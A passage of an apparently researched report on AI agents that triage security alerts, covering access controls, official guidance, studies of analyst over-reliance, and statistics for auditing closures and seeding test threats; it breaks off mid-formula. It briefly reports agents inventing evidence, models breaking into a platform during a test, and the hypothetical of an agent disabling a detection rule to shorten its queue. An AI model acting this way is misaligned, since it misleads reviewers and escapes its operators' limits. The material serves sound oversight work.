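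Requiring approval for every closure might still take more work than it is worth. At the rates in Bono's trial, an analyst who could see the agent's verdict would read about 68 closed emails and raise about nine false alarms for every threat recovered. Waiting does little harm here, so approval is worthwhile if catching the average missed threat justifies that work. It probably does for emails to people who can approve large payments, but may not for crude scams that other defences would stop. A team can require approval for some kinds of item and not others.

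### How Superhuman limits its agents

The software company Superhuman runs five agents on one platform, which its security engineer Tarpan describes in *New Threats Demand New Approaches*. The threat intelligence triage agent takes alerts from a queue, triages them autonomously, passes critical ones to specialised agents and publishes structured reports. The other four answer analysts' questions, write detection rules, simulate attacks and help staff during incidents.

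Superhuman had already used a language model to cut the first stage of triage from 30–45 minutes per ticket to about four. But each new agent needed its own copy of the supporting software. On the shared platform, engineers create an agent from two settings files, a page of written instructions and a set of plugins. The model reads the instructions, while the platform reads the settings, which list the agent's tools, network access and step limit.

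The agent never holds a password or access key. Its requests go through a proxy, a separate program that adds the credentials to each request and forwards it. Of the agents, only the one that simulates attacks can reach the open internet. The others open web pages through a tool that filters the content, limits how often they can use it and, for some of them, replaces long pages with a summary.

Each of the platform's controls limits some failures and leaves others untouched.

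| Control | Failure it limits | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials kept outside the agent | An attacker's text makes the agent reveal a password | An attacker's text makes the agent misuse a tool it already has |
| No direct internet access | The agent sends data to a website an attacker chose | The agent believes a false claim that survives filtering |
| Read-only instructions and plugins | The agent's rules change while it is running | The rules were wrong from the start |
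| Caps on repeated tool calls | The agent retries endlessly and runs up costs | The agent stops before it finds the evidence |
| Checks before and after tool calls | The agent takes a prohibited action | The agent takes a permitted action for a bad reason |
| Signed plugins | Someone changes a plugin without approval | An approver signs a harmful change |

These controls limit what a mistaken or manipulated agent can reach, but they don't correct a wrong verdict. If the hospital had used this platform, the agent could still have closed the freight report with every control working perfectly.

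Caps on tool calls could cause wrong closures. In ALERT-BENCH, agents often closed real attacks after finding no records, and an agent that runs out of searches may do the same. A team that uses caps should have the software escalate any investigation that reaches its cap.

e2e-assure uses a control that examines the verdict more directly. Its AI must cite the log events behind a conclusion, and ordinary code retrieves those events and checks them against the AI's claims. This can catch invented evidence before anyone acts on it. It can't reveal an attack in logs that the AI never searched, and e2e-assure acknowledges that accurate evidence can still appear to support a wrong conclusion.

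### What went wrong on Superhuman's platform

The first time someone proposed a change to a plugin, Superhuman's team approved it in five minutes. It looked like a documentation edit to clarify a section on duplicate detection. On a second look, the reviewer noticed that it affected how the triage agent decided whether an alert was critical. Documentation doesn't affect how ordinary software runs, but an agent reads some of it as instructions, so a small change in wording can change the agent's verdicts.

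Superhuman now requires the platform team to sign every plugin update, as it does for changes to the platform's code. A hurried reviewer could still miss a harmful change in wording and sign the update. Tarpan acknowledges that engineers can't test written instructions piece by piece as they test code, and recommends running evaluations. Before signing an update, a team could run its saved cases with the old and new wording and read every case where the verdict changed.

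In another incident, Superhuman's agents sent each other duplicate work. The triage process sent an alert to a second agent to investigate. That agent found something related to the alert and sent it back for triage, which treated it as new and called the second agent again. A cap on each investigation may not stop a loop like this, because every handover can start a new investigation with its own cap.

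Superhuman fixed the loop by giving each task an identifier derived from the event that started it. The platform stores the identifier for seven days to recognise repeated work. This limits duplication, but it doesn't show whether the first investigation reached the right answer. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes a worse loop, in which agents keep handing tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources and starts producing false outputs.

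Superhuman noticed the loop because the queue grew sharply overnight. A change to what counts as critical could be much harder to spot. If the change led the agent to rate fewer alerts as critical, the team might see only that it had fewer urgent alerts to handle.

Tarpan reports that the number of detection rules in use rose from about 360 to 720, but gives no figures for accuracy or missed threats. Superhuman's account is therefore better evidence about how to limit an agent's access than about how well an agent triages.

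### Whether approval is worth the delay

An approver who takes half an hour to respond may be too late to stop an attacker. e2e-assure cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike, which found that criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they entered to another. In one intrusion, they were stealing data within four minutes. Vectra AI notes that another vendor measured an average of 34 minutes for the same year, and that both averages come from private data.

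Slankamenac warns that requiring approval for every step tends to bring back the delay that automation removed. e2e-assure admits that its own rules partly do this because the most consequential actions need a person's approval. It tries to shorten the wait by having the AI gather the evidence and prepare the proposal, so the approver begins with a complete case.

Frequent requests can also weaken approval itself. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post for NIST, Fisher (2026) warns that people who receive too many requests may start approving them by reflex, as explained in @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. One alternative in the post is a "flight plan", a range of actions that someone approves in advance. An authority table can serve the same purpose if software stops the agent from going beyond it.

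Speed is a strong reason to let an agent isolate a laptop alone, but a weak reason to let it close an item. A harmless report can sit in a queue for an hour without helping an attacker, and a real threat is safer waiting there than closed. The reason to let an agent close items is to save analysts' time. In Elastic's example, an agent closed 5,000 alerts a month and saved 1,250 hours. If a person spent three minutes approving each closure, the team would lose 250 of those hours, and three minutes may not be enough for an independent check.

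One argument for giving agents less autonomy is that they lack knowledge about the organisation. Priyesh Bansal, who leads identity and security products at the AI company Cerebras, told SC Media that an agent may correctly identify a problem without understanding the consequences of fixing it. Engineers often have to work out what depends on a live system before they change it. Bansal would judge an agent's risk by what it can do, what data it can access and how exposed its environment is. These are sensible grounds for restricting blocks and account changes, but like the Australian guidance, they could underrate the risk of closing an item, because the harm comes from the work that nobody does afterwards.

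Most teams that use AI in their SOC still keep people closely involved. Vectra AI reports figures from a 2026 survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners that the research firm ViB ran for another vendor. Vectra AI doesn't name the vendor, but the survey is almost certainly the one in Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, because the sample size and several results match. About 40% of respondents used AI in their SOC, and they gave these answers about its authority.

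| What the AI may do | Share of teams using AI |
|---|---|
| Triage with read-only access | 13% |
| Recommend actions for a person to carry out | 44% |
| Carry out low-risk actions | 30% |
| Also carry out medium-risk actions | 13% |

Probably 43% let AI carry out at least low-risk actions, though Vectra AI stresses that only 30% do. The four answers add up to 100%, so the 30% excludes the 13% that allow medium-risk actions and presumably allow low-risk ones too.

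On a separate question about how teams check the AI's verdicts, 57% of respondents said a person must review every verdict before closure, 40% said senior analysts check a sample, and 5% said they had no formal process. So nearly half may already let AI close some items that nobody reads. The question had only about 100 respondents, so the 57% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points even if the sample was representative.

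The same respondents had reason to be cautious. Only 30% said the AI agreed with experienced analysts at least 90% of the time. Another 44% put agreement between 70% and 89%, and 22% between 50% and 69%. Some disagreements are harmless false alarms, so these figures don't show how often the AI missed a real threat. But a team whose agent disagrees with analysts on one item in five should find out whether the errors are mostly false alarms or missed threats before letting it close anything alone.

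### What official guidance recommends

The main government guide on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, released on 1 May with the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies. It recommends human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. When an agent is uncertain, it should stop and escalate by default. Operators should increase autonomy in stages and reduce it after failures.

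The guide's advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive is hard to apply to triage. Taken literally, it would rule out most triage agents, which read confidential logs and decide whether to dismiss possible attacks. Yet the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance for defenders, published less than four weeks later, includes automated triage among the uses of AI. A team could reconcile the two by starting agents on items where a missed threat would do little harm.

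The joint guide also suggests requiring several agents to agree on moderate-stakes actions, and requiring human approval as well for high-stakes ones. Agreement between agents may add little protection if they make the same mistakes.

Two months later, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. In response, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that organisations should increase agents' autonomy only as their confidence and safeguards mature. It also asked for ways to interrupt agents while they work, which a SOC would need to stop a run of mistaken blocks or closures.

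NIST has concentrated on identity and access. On 27 October, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity and only minimal, temporary, revocable access. Its permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. Superhuman's platform follows much of this approach by enforcing access outside the model. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

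NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project will provide more detailed guidance by adapting NIST's main catalogue of security controls to AI, which US federal agencies must now call "super intelligence". NIST plans versions for single agents and for groups of agents.

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software risks, covers ways that agents can fail or come under attack. The joint government guide recommends OWASP's work for planning against attacks, including its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. The guide warns that OWASP's older list for language models may miss some attacks specific to agents. These lists can help a team think of what might go wrong with each action, but the team still has to decide how much authority to give the agent.

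The newest guidance on incidents also leaves out wrong closures. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that use them. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits or controls. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out. Mistakenly closing a hundred real attacks would not meet the definition, because closing items is the agent's job, though switching off a detection rule to shorten its queue could. A SOC that adopts this definition needs a separate category for missed threats.

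## Checking what the agent has closed

Rereading closed items is normally the job of analysts who use the agent every day, so it matters how they regard the agent and how carefully they still check its work.

### What practitioners delegate and what they fear

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. They were seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or chief information security officers, and three red teamers, who attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses. The interviews lasted 79 minutes on average. Participants listed possible uses for a language model and placed them on a grid by how useful and feasible they seemed. They then drew their ideal workflow and argued against it. Finally, the interviewer described five risks,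 and participants rated each one and suggested ways to reduce it.

The participants were most comfortable delegating tasks that involve text. Almost all said models help them summarise threat intelligence, and they tended to rate using them to write reports as useful and feasible. They also thought a model could help with triage, especially if it could compare a new alert with old ones, but most wanted it to assist an analyst rather than decide alone. One analyst who had tried this found the model too generic for customers' systems. A manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because it had no information about the organisation's normal routine.

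Some participants would go further. One analyst argued that acting late is riskier than wrongly locking an account, which an administrator can undo the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees already used a model to automate part of its alert response, including triage of "impossible traveller" alerts, which are triggered when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

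Letting a model summarise intelligence may mean delegating more than the participants thought. An analyst who reads only the summary of a twelve-page report has let the model decide which details matter. If the summary leaves out the one detail that concerns the organisation, the analyst will probably close the report.

Earlier research on security operations centers mostly recorded complaints about false alarms. As the practitioners interviewed here delegated more, they began to worry more about missed threats. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." In almost every interview, participants rated over-reliance the highest of the five risks, mainly because it could let a real attack through. Most wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people, though every extra false alarm takes up some of the time the model saved.

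The interviewer listed over-reliance as a risk and defined it as something that can weaken human oversight, so the ranking shows only that participants feared it more than the other four risks on the list. Many participants also raised prompt injection, even though it wasn't listed.

Participants mostly blamed people rather than models for over-reliance, and Thurner and colleagues sort the participants' explanations into seven causes. Analysts who know less about a subject tend to trust the model more. Constant use weakens their ability to check answers independently, and as trust grows, uncritical acceptance becomes normal. Analysts under time pressure are tempted to use the model's answer as a shortcut, and exhausted analysts have less attention for checking it. A model can also give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer, and analysts who share a decision with an AI feel less responsible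 for it. A few participants admitted that they didn't always verify what a model told them.

Some of these causes get worse when the model works well. One manager described how people might skip a review because the tool has been reliable, then skip more, until the model is making decisions that nobody chose to give it. A model that makes very few mistakes may leave analysts least prepared to notice one, though an engineer argued, correctly, that over-reliance wouldn't matter if the model never made any.

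The participants suggested giving models more context, having one or two people verify the output, checking one model's output with another model, asking for reasons and sources, and training staff. Few of the technical safeguards were in use. Almost everyone mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, but only one participant reported using it. Others doubted that reasons and sources would help, because a model can produce persuasive reasons for a wrong answer. Participants also suggested running automatic tests whenever the system changes, which is the only suggestion that would show a SOC how often its model misses threats.

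The study records what practitioners believe, which may differ from what they do. Most of them worked in Western Europe, and people interested in language models were probably more likely to volunteer.

### Whether analysts still check

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's drafts with the reports analysts filed. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university SOC during 14 months of fieldwork and built an agent called the Companion. It searches logs, looks up indicators and drafts the report an analyst files when closing a ticket, but it can't close the ticket itself. Six experienced analysts chose to use it on 108 tickets.

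The analysts usually either filed the draft almost unchanged or wrote their own report. The median filed report scored 96.7% for similarity to its draft, on a scale where a report written from scratch scores about 50%. Only 17 tickets included another message from an analyst to the Companion after the opening request. Near the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the fear of over-reliance. The analysts read the drafts, changed a third of the verdicts and caught some errors. One analyst asked where a suspicious domain had come from and discovered that the Companion had invented it.

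But the paper's counts imply that 34 of the analysts' 36 changes made a verdict less serious, and only two made one more serious. The analysts didn't overturn any of the Companion's 38 benign verdicts, which may all have been right, since the Companion tended to be overcautious. For example, it was unsure about 15 alerts for a kind of network tunnel that is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. Nobody reinvestigated the tickets independently, so the study shows that these analysts corrected false alarms, but not whether they would have noticed a threat the Companion had missed. In Bono's trial, seeing a wrong "harmless" verdict made analysts much more likely to miss the threat.

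Analysts became much more willing to use the Companion once its drafts included screenshots of the pages it had consulted. They used it on three tickets in the first four weeks and on 105 after the change. A screenshot protects well against invented evidence because the model can't write it, but like e2e-assure's check of cited logs, it can't show what the agent failed to look for.

Presenting an agent's work better doesn't always make the people checking it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. People who saw a standard record of the agent's steps missed small but important errors. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM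 Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a fault.

A SOC therefore can't judge its reviewers by how confident they feel or how long they spend. ISC2's *Rethinking AI Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026) surveyed 856 security professionals who use AI. It found that 63% spent more time reviewing AI output than a year earlier, and 62% were highly concerned about over-reliance. Yet 24% said their employers often or very often expected them to act on AI output without fully understanding how the AI produced it. In the SANS Institute's 2026 AI survey, covered in OODA Loop's *The best defense against AI attacks*, 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings in AI that detects or responds to threats, including confident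 answers that proved wrong. Many practitioners are wary of AI, but neither survey measured how many of its errors they catch.

### Whether analysts lose the skill to check

A careful reviewer still needs to know what an attack looks like. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes Bainbridge's 1983 concern that former manual operators were supervising automated systems with skills that later generations couldn't be expected to have. A SOC could face the same problem, since junior analysts probably learn what is normal by closing many harmless alerts, and an agent takes over that work.

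There is little direct evidence that AI is eroding analysts' skills. ISC2 found that 37% of respondents thought AI had reduced hands-on learning at work and 36% thought it hadn't. The Nation's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* cites only a forecast, by the consultancy Gartner, that 75% of SOC teams will see basic analysis skills erode by 2030. Employers do seem to be adjusting. The SANS Institute reports that 73% of practitioners said AI had changed their team's training requirements, up from 51% in 2025.

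People may also learn from working with a model. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 34 people worked on identifying phishing emails and 24 on identifying network intrusions, all with a language model's help. The model improved their performance, and the researchers also saw a learning effect when participants later worked alone.

This is encouraging for tools like the Companion, which leave the decision to an analyst. It is less relevant to agents that close items themselves, because analysts can't learn from alerts they never see. A short experiment also can't show what happens to a team over several years.

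*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that people regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. SOC analysts can get this practice by triaging closed items again without seeing the agent's verdict, which also shows whether the agent was right.

### Comparing ways to review closures

Reviewers get tired when they have to approve every verdict. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that requires five decisions a day from its reviewer with one that requires five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the second reviewer is likely to keep clicking "approve", so requiring approval for everything can be less safe than requiring it for less. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that review can stop working long before any visible failure, because people keep approving items after they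 have stopped understanding them.

Attackers could target the analysts who check what the agent has closed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. An attacker might only need to send a SOC several hundred suspicious but harmless emails before the malicious one.

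Rereading with the verdict hidden takes too long to do for every closure, and it is easy to do badly. A reviewer who knows that the agent closed every item in the batch knows the verdict even though the screen doesn't show it. The team should mix in some items the agent escalated and remove the agent's explanation from every item in the batch.

A second agent can check every item the first one closed. At the 11 cents per alert that Tsegai and colleagues report for AIDA, checking 10,000 closures would cost about $1,100. The second agent should see only the original item and run its own searches, unlike AIDA's challenger, which sees the first agent's proposed verdict. Because the two agents may share errors, their disagreements are more useful than their agreement, and give a person a short list of closures to read.

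The remaining option is to have people review only selected items. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that Microsoft argued to a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Selecting by impact works well if ordinary code can identify the important machines, accounts and services. Selecting by uncertainty is riskier if it relies on the agent's own confidence, since an agent can be very confident when it wrongly closes an item.

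Selecting by impact would still leave gaps, because an intruder can start on an unimportant computer and move to a more important one. In the freight example, the computer that contacted the criminals' address was at a reception desk, and few hospitals would list it as critical.

These methods work better together. The hospital could have a person read every proposed closure that involves a critical system, with the agent's verdict hidden. A second agent could check the rest and pass any disagreement to a person. People would also need to read a random sample of the closures both agents agreed on, because nothing else would reveal an error that both agents made.

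### What an audit of closures can show

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 items a month, of which 100 are real threats, and its agent handles them as follows.

| | Real threats | Harmless items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 95 | 705 | 800 |
| Closed | 5 | 9,195 | 9,200 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The agent's recall is 95%, but the team doesn't know this because it sees only the 95 threats among the escalated items. The other five are among the 9,200 closed items, about one in every 1,840.

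The team decides to read 300 closures, chosen at random. If C is the number of closures, K the number of missed threats among them and n the number the team reads, then:

Chance of finding no missed threat ≈ (1 − n/C)^K

Here that is (1 − 300/9,200)^5, or about 85%. Most months, the team will read 300 closures and find nothing wrong.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed threat, the team would need to read:

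n ≈ C × (1 − 0.05^(1/K)) = 9,200 × (1 − 0.05^(1/5)) ≈ 4,150

At five minutes each, this would take about 350 hours a month, more than two full-time analysts work. This estimate assumes that the reader recognises every threat. If readers overlook 17% of threats, as Bono found for analysts working without the agent, they would need to read about 5,000.

A clean audit of 300 closures doesn't rule out a far worse agent. If the agent had missed about 90 threats among all its closures, the audit would still have a 5% chance of finding none of them, so 90 is the upper limit at 95% confidence. With 95 threats caught and 90 missed, recall would be only 51%.

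Audits become more useful as they accumulate. If the team reads 300 closures every month for a year and finds no missed threats, it can again rule out more than about 90 misses, this time for the whole year. The agent caught 1,140 threats in that year, so its recall was at least about 93%. The agent in the example misses 60 threats a year. Twelve audits would find about two of them on average and would have an 86% chance of finding at least one. But the team can only combine the monthly results if the agent and the threats stay much the same.

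### What a seeded test can show

A seeded test is a known threat that the team places in the queue to see whether the agent, or a reviewer, catches it. Suppose the team seeds 60 threats and the agent escalates them all. If p is the agent's miss rate and its errors are independent, the chance of catching all 60 is (1 − p)^60. Setting this to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If the agent catches every threat planted in a test, the team can be 95% confident that its miss rate for similar threats is below about 3 divided by the number planted. Planting about 60 threats therefore gives a bound of about 5%, and a bound of 1% would take about 300.

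Sixty seeds can give a better estimate of recall than 300 audited closures because every seed is a threat, while almost every closure is harmless. The agent in the example misses 5% of threats, so it would catch all 60 seeds only about 5% of the time and would more often miss about three. But three misses in 60 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 1% to 14%.

These figures hold only if the seeds resemble real threats. Teams write seeds from attacks they know about, and the model may have read about the same attacks in training. Suppose one in ten real threats uses a cover story that always fools the agent, but none of the seeds do. The agent could catch every seed and still miss at least 10% of real threats.

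Near-copies of the same attack also add little. If the 60 seeds are ten versions each of six attacks, and the agent treats all versions of an attack alike, the team has effectively run six tests. Catching all six shows only that the miss rate is below about 39%.

Seeding threat intelligence takes more work, because the right answer depends on the organisation. The hospital could take a real report about another industry, change the target to hospitals, and plant a matching connection in its logs. An experienced analyst who hasn't seen the agent's verdict should confirm that the altered report deserves escalation. Someone also needs to keep a private list of the seeds, so that nobody shuts down a server over an invented attack and the agent doesn't later use a seed as evidence about a real item.

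### How the agent compares with people

The five missed threats in the example matter less if people would have missed more. Suppose that without an agent the analysts can read only half the items, chosen at random, and catch 80% of the threats they read. They read 50 of the 100 threats, catch 40 and miss 60, so an agent with 40% recall would match them. The example's agent appears to do far better.

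That comparison counts every escalated threat as caught, but an analyst still has to recognise it. If analysts recognise 80% of the threats the agent escalates, they catch 76 of the 95, and the team misses 24 in total. The agent then breaks even at 50% recall.

Analysts also wouldn't choose their half at random. If they pick the most suspicious items, and these include 80 of the 100 threats, they catch 64 after overlooking a fifth. To match that, the agent needs 64% recall if analysts catch every threat it escalates, or 80% if they overlook a fifth of those too.

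Some agents may not reach that level. In another of Canale's experiments in a simulated network, a model reviewed 59 alerts in which it could see evidence of an attack and closed 21 to 31 of them. Its recall on these alerts was therefore 47% to 64%, which could be better than that of people who read a random half but worse than that of people who choose well. The model also closed about 90% of the false alarms. Of 39 attacks that had reached the model's queue as alerts, 12 to 17 disappeared from the analysts' view entirely.

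A count of misses also leaves out shared errors and how much harm each miss does. Five missed threats could be worse than 60 if one of the five is an intruder who controls the hospital's servers and the 60 are mostly crude scams. A team should compare misses separately for the threats it fears most, even though the numbers will be small.

The team in the example can read 5,000 items a month, and the agent sends it only 800. If the team also read 4,200 closed items, it would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five misses, provided readers recognise it. But it would find only two or three of them on average and would save no time. Reading a few hundred well-chosen closures is a better use of the time the agent frees up.

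### A monitoring routine

A SOC can combine several checks, because each one finds errors that others would miss.

| Check | When | What it can find | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of closures | Every month | Real threats the agent closed | Rare misses, and threats the reviewer doesn't recognise |
| Seeded tests | Every week | Falling recall on known kinds of threat | Kinds of threat nobody thought to seed |
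| Repeat runs | Every quarter and after a change | Verdicts that vary between runs | Mistakes the agent makes every time |
| Retests on saved cases | After every model or prompt change | Verdicts the change has altered | Threats unlike the saved cases |
| Tracing incidents back | After every confirmed incident | Misses that led to real harm | Intrusions nobody has discovered |

The audit should concentrate on the closures most likely to be wrong or to do harm. These include items that matched something in the logs, items that involved an important system, items the agent closed after its searches found nothing, and items on which a second agent reached a different verdict. Suppose 1,200 of the 9,200 closures fit this description and contain four of the five missed threats. If the team reads 250 of these and 50 of the other 8,000, it has about a 61% chance of finding at least one miss, compared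 with 15% if it picks all 300 at random.

The team then has to correct for the uneven sample. Each miss found among the risky closures represents about 1,200/250 = 4.8 misses, and each one found among the ordinary closures represents about 8,000/50 = 160. The estimate for ordinary closures will be very rough because the team read only 50 of them. But if it read none, it couldn't tell if its idea of a risky closure was wrong.

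The analyst who would have to work on a reopened item should not do the audit, because that analyst has a reason to agree with the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* similarly recommends that people who oversee an AI's output not benefit from approving it.

Reviewers need testing too. In the example, someone who reads 300 random closures a month would come across a real miss only about once every six months. The team could plant ten known threats in each monthly batch, which would give reviewers something to find and show how often they overlook a threat.

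*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also suggests tracking whether people disagree with an agent less over time. A fall in disagreement could mean that the agent has improved or that reviewers have stopped thinking. Planted errors help to distinguish the two, because reviewers who have stopped thinking will miss more of them.

Seeds for the agent should go through the live queue, because replaying saved text tests only part of the system. If a log source stops sending data, for example, the agent's searches will come back empty and it may start closing real attacks, even though nobody has changed the model. Twenty live seeds a month would give the team 60 each quarter.

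A quarter's 60 seeds will reveal a collapse in recall but may not reveal a gradual decline. An agent with a true miss rate of 5% would miss seven or more seeds only about 3% of the time, so seven misses would be a strong warning. But if the miss rate had doubled to 10%, the agent would still miss seven or more only about 39% of the time. The team should look into each missed seed rather than wait for the total to look alarming.

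Analysts need to rerun the agent on only a few important cases. If the agent wrongly closes a case in 5% of runs, 20 runs of that case have about a 64% chance of including at least one wrong closure, and 59 runs have a 95% chance.

After any change to the model, its instructions or its tools, the team should replay its saved cases and compare the results case by case before the agent closes anything else alone. If the old and new versions each miss three of 60 threats, but not any of the same ones, the totals match even though the new version closes three threats that the old one caught. To catch changes that a vendor doesn't announce, the team could run a small fixed set of cases every night and investigate if the verdicts shift. The team also has to restart its running total of audits after a change.

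When the SOC confirms an incident, it should search the items the agent closed for the attacker's domains, addresses, accounts and machines, going back to before the attack began. If the agent closed an early sign, the team has found a missed threat and can measure how much time the closure gave the attacker. This works only if the SOC keeps the closed items long enough, along with the evidence the agent had and the versions of the model and instructions it used.

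The team should then reopen other closures that rest on the same mistake. In the freight example, the hospital might search for every report the agent closed because the campaign targeted another industry, even though an indicator matched the hospital's logs. It could also add the case to its saved tests and write several new seeds that vary the details, to check whether a later change fixes the mistake in general or only in that one case.

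## Deciding who accepts the remaining risk and when acceptance ends

Audits and seeded tests help an organisation estimate how many threats its agent misses. Someone then has to decide whether that number is acceptable. *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2022) describes four responses to a risk. An organisation can avoid it by giving up the activity that causes it, reduce it with safeguards, share some of the cost with another party such as an insurer, or accept it.

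Most organisations will combine these responses. The hospital might avoid the risk for alerts about its backup system by having people read them all, and reduce it elsewhere by auditing closures. It could then insure against part of the cost of an intrusion and accept the remaining risk.

### What counts as acceptance

In its general guidance on risk, the international standards body ISO (2018) describes acceptance as retaining a risk "by informed decision". Decision makers should know how large the remaining risk is and what assumptions the estimate depends on. They could act on an estimate that the agent probably closes about five real threats a month by mistake and might be closing fifteen, but a warning that it may make mistakes doesn't tell them enough.

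Whoever accepts the remaining risk also needs the authority to do so. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) gives the decision to a senior official. Others may analyse the risk and propose a response, but the official can't delegate the acceptance. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), usually known as ISO 27001, requires an organisation to identify an owner for each risk and get that owner to accept what remains after treatment, but it doesn't specify the owner's rank.

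Quinn and colleagues suggest that the owner of a low-impact system can often approve its safeguards, but that systems with more serious potential consequences need more oversight. A triage agent needs that additional oversight even if it only reads logs, because closing an item can let a serious attack through.

Quinn and colleagues' example of an acceptable risk is the theft of a computer from a company's reception area. They put the chance of theft at 75% and the loss at $2,000, for an expected loss of $1,500. The owner accepts the risk because the computer holds nothing confidential. The computer in the freight report was also at a reception desk, but its price hardly matters if criminals can use it to reach patient records.

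Acceptance needs a limit too, and ISO recommends setting the criteria at the start of the assessment. An organisation that waits until it has seen the agent's results may be tempted to choose a limit the agent already meets.

Acceptance should have an expiry date. NIST lets an official drop the date if monitoring is good enough to support a continuing decision, but few SOCs could claim such monitoring for a triage agent. In the earlier example, a team needed a year of clean audits to show that recall was at least about 93%, and it had to start again whenever the agent changed.

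An organisation that ignores a risk still carries it, so ignoring a risk is a form of acceptance rather than a fifth response. Quinn and colleagues call this implicit acceptance. They note that many incidents became notorious because senior leaders didn't know that managers below them were accepting serious risks. A SOC manager who lets an agent close items without reporting how many it might get wrong puts leaders in that position, as does one whose analysts never reach half the queue.

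### The analyst's share and the organisation's

An analyst who works with an agent accepts that its output may be wrong. The organisation can reasonably expect the analyst to read the evidence in a case, follow the procedure and report mistakes. But the analyst can't accept the consequences of a missed threat on behalf of the hospital and its patients. The analyst also usually doesn't choose the model, the number of verdicts to review or the size of the audit.

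Leehealey, an executive at the software company Strike48, quotes Keven Knight, the chief executive of a security firm, as saying that accountability for security decisions "cannot be transferred". He is right if he means that an organisation can't hand its responsibility to software, but blame can still move quite easily from one person to another.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied high-profile accidents involving automated systems and found that people may blame a human who had limited control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, according to EPIC's summary of the idea. University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* connects this to the promise that a "human in the loop" can always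 override the machine, although shared control is more complicated in practice.

Suppose the hospital requires a person to approve every closure and gives each analyst 300 a day. In a seven-hour day, the analyst has 84 seconds for each one. At the rates in the 10,000-item example, one closed item in 1,840 is a real threat, so each analyst will see one about every six working days. At the 46% miss rate that Bono found when analysts saw a wrong "harmless" verdict, an analyst who works 220 days a year will approve the closure of about 16 real threats.

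The hospital can do this calculation before anyone starts the job. The 16 mistakes are a predictable result of the work the hospital designed, so Elish's idea fits well. The analyst can reject any verdict but doesn't have time to examine them all.

The idea fits less well when the analyst has real control. Someone who reviews ten cases a day, with the evidence and enough time, deserves some of the blame for approving one without opening it. If the agent closes items alone, no analyst has approved them, so blame may fall on the named owner that Patel recommends for each agent. An owner who can't pause the agent or pay for more checking is much like the overloaded analyst.

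Logs can make unfair blame more likely. A label such as "AI suggested, human approved", which Patel recommends, doesn't show whether the analyst had a realistic chance of noticing the mistake. The SOC should also record how long the analyst had the case open, what evidence was on the screen and how many other cases they handled that day.

David Warshavski of Tonic Security told ISMS.online that organisations should decide who is accountable for an agent's mistakes, and that security and AI teams can't do this without others such as legal and operations staff. If the hospital waits until after an incident to decide, whoever approved the closure will be easy to blame.

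### A one-page acceptance record

Suppose the hospital has the queue from the 10,000-item example. The agent escalates 95 real threats a month and caught 57 of last quarter's 60 seeded threats. The team read 900 closures that quarter and found no missed threats.

The seeded tests suggest a miss rate of 5%, with a range of about 1% to 14%. If m is the miss rate and the seeds resemble real threats, then:

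Missed threats a month ≈ 95 × m / (1 − m)

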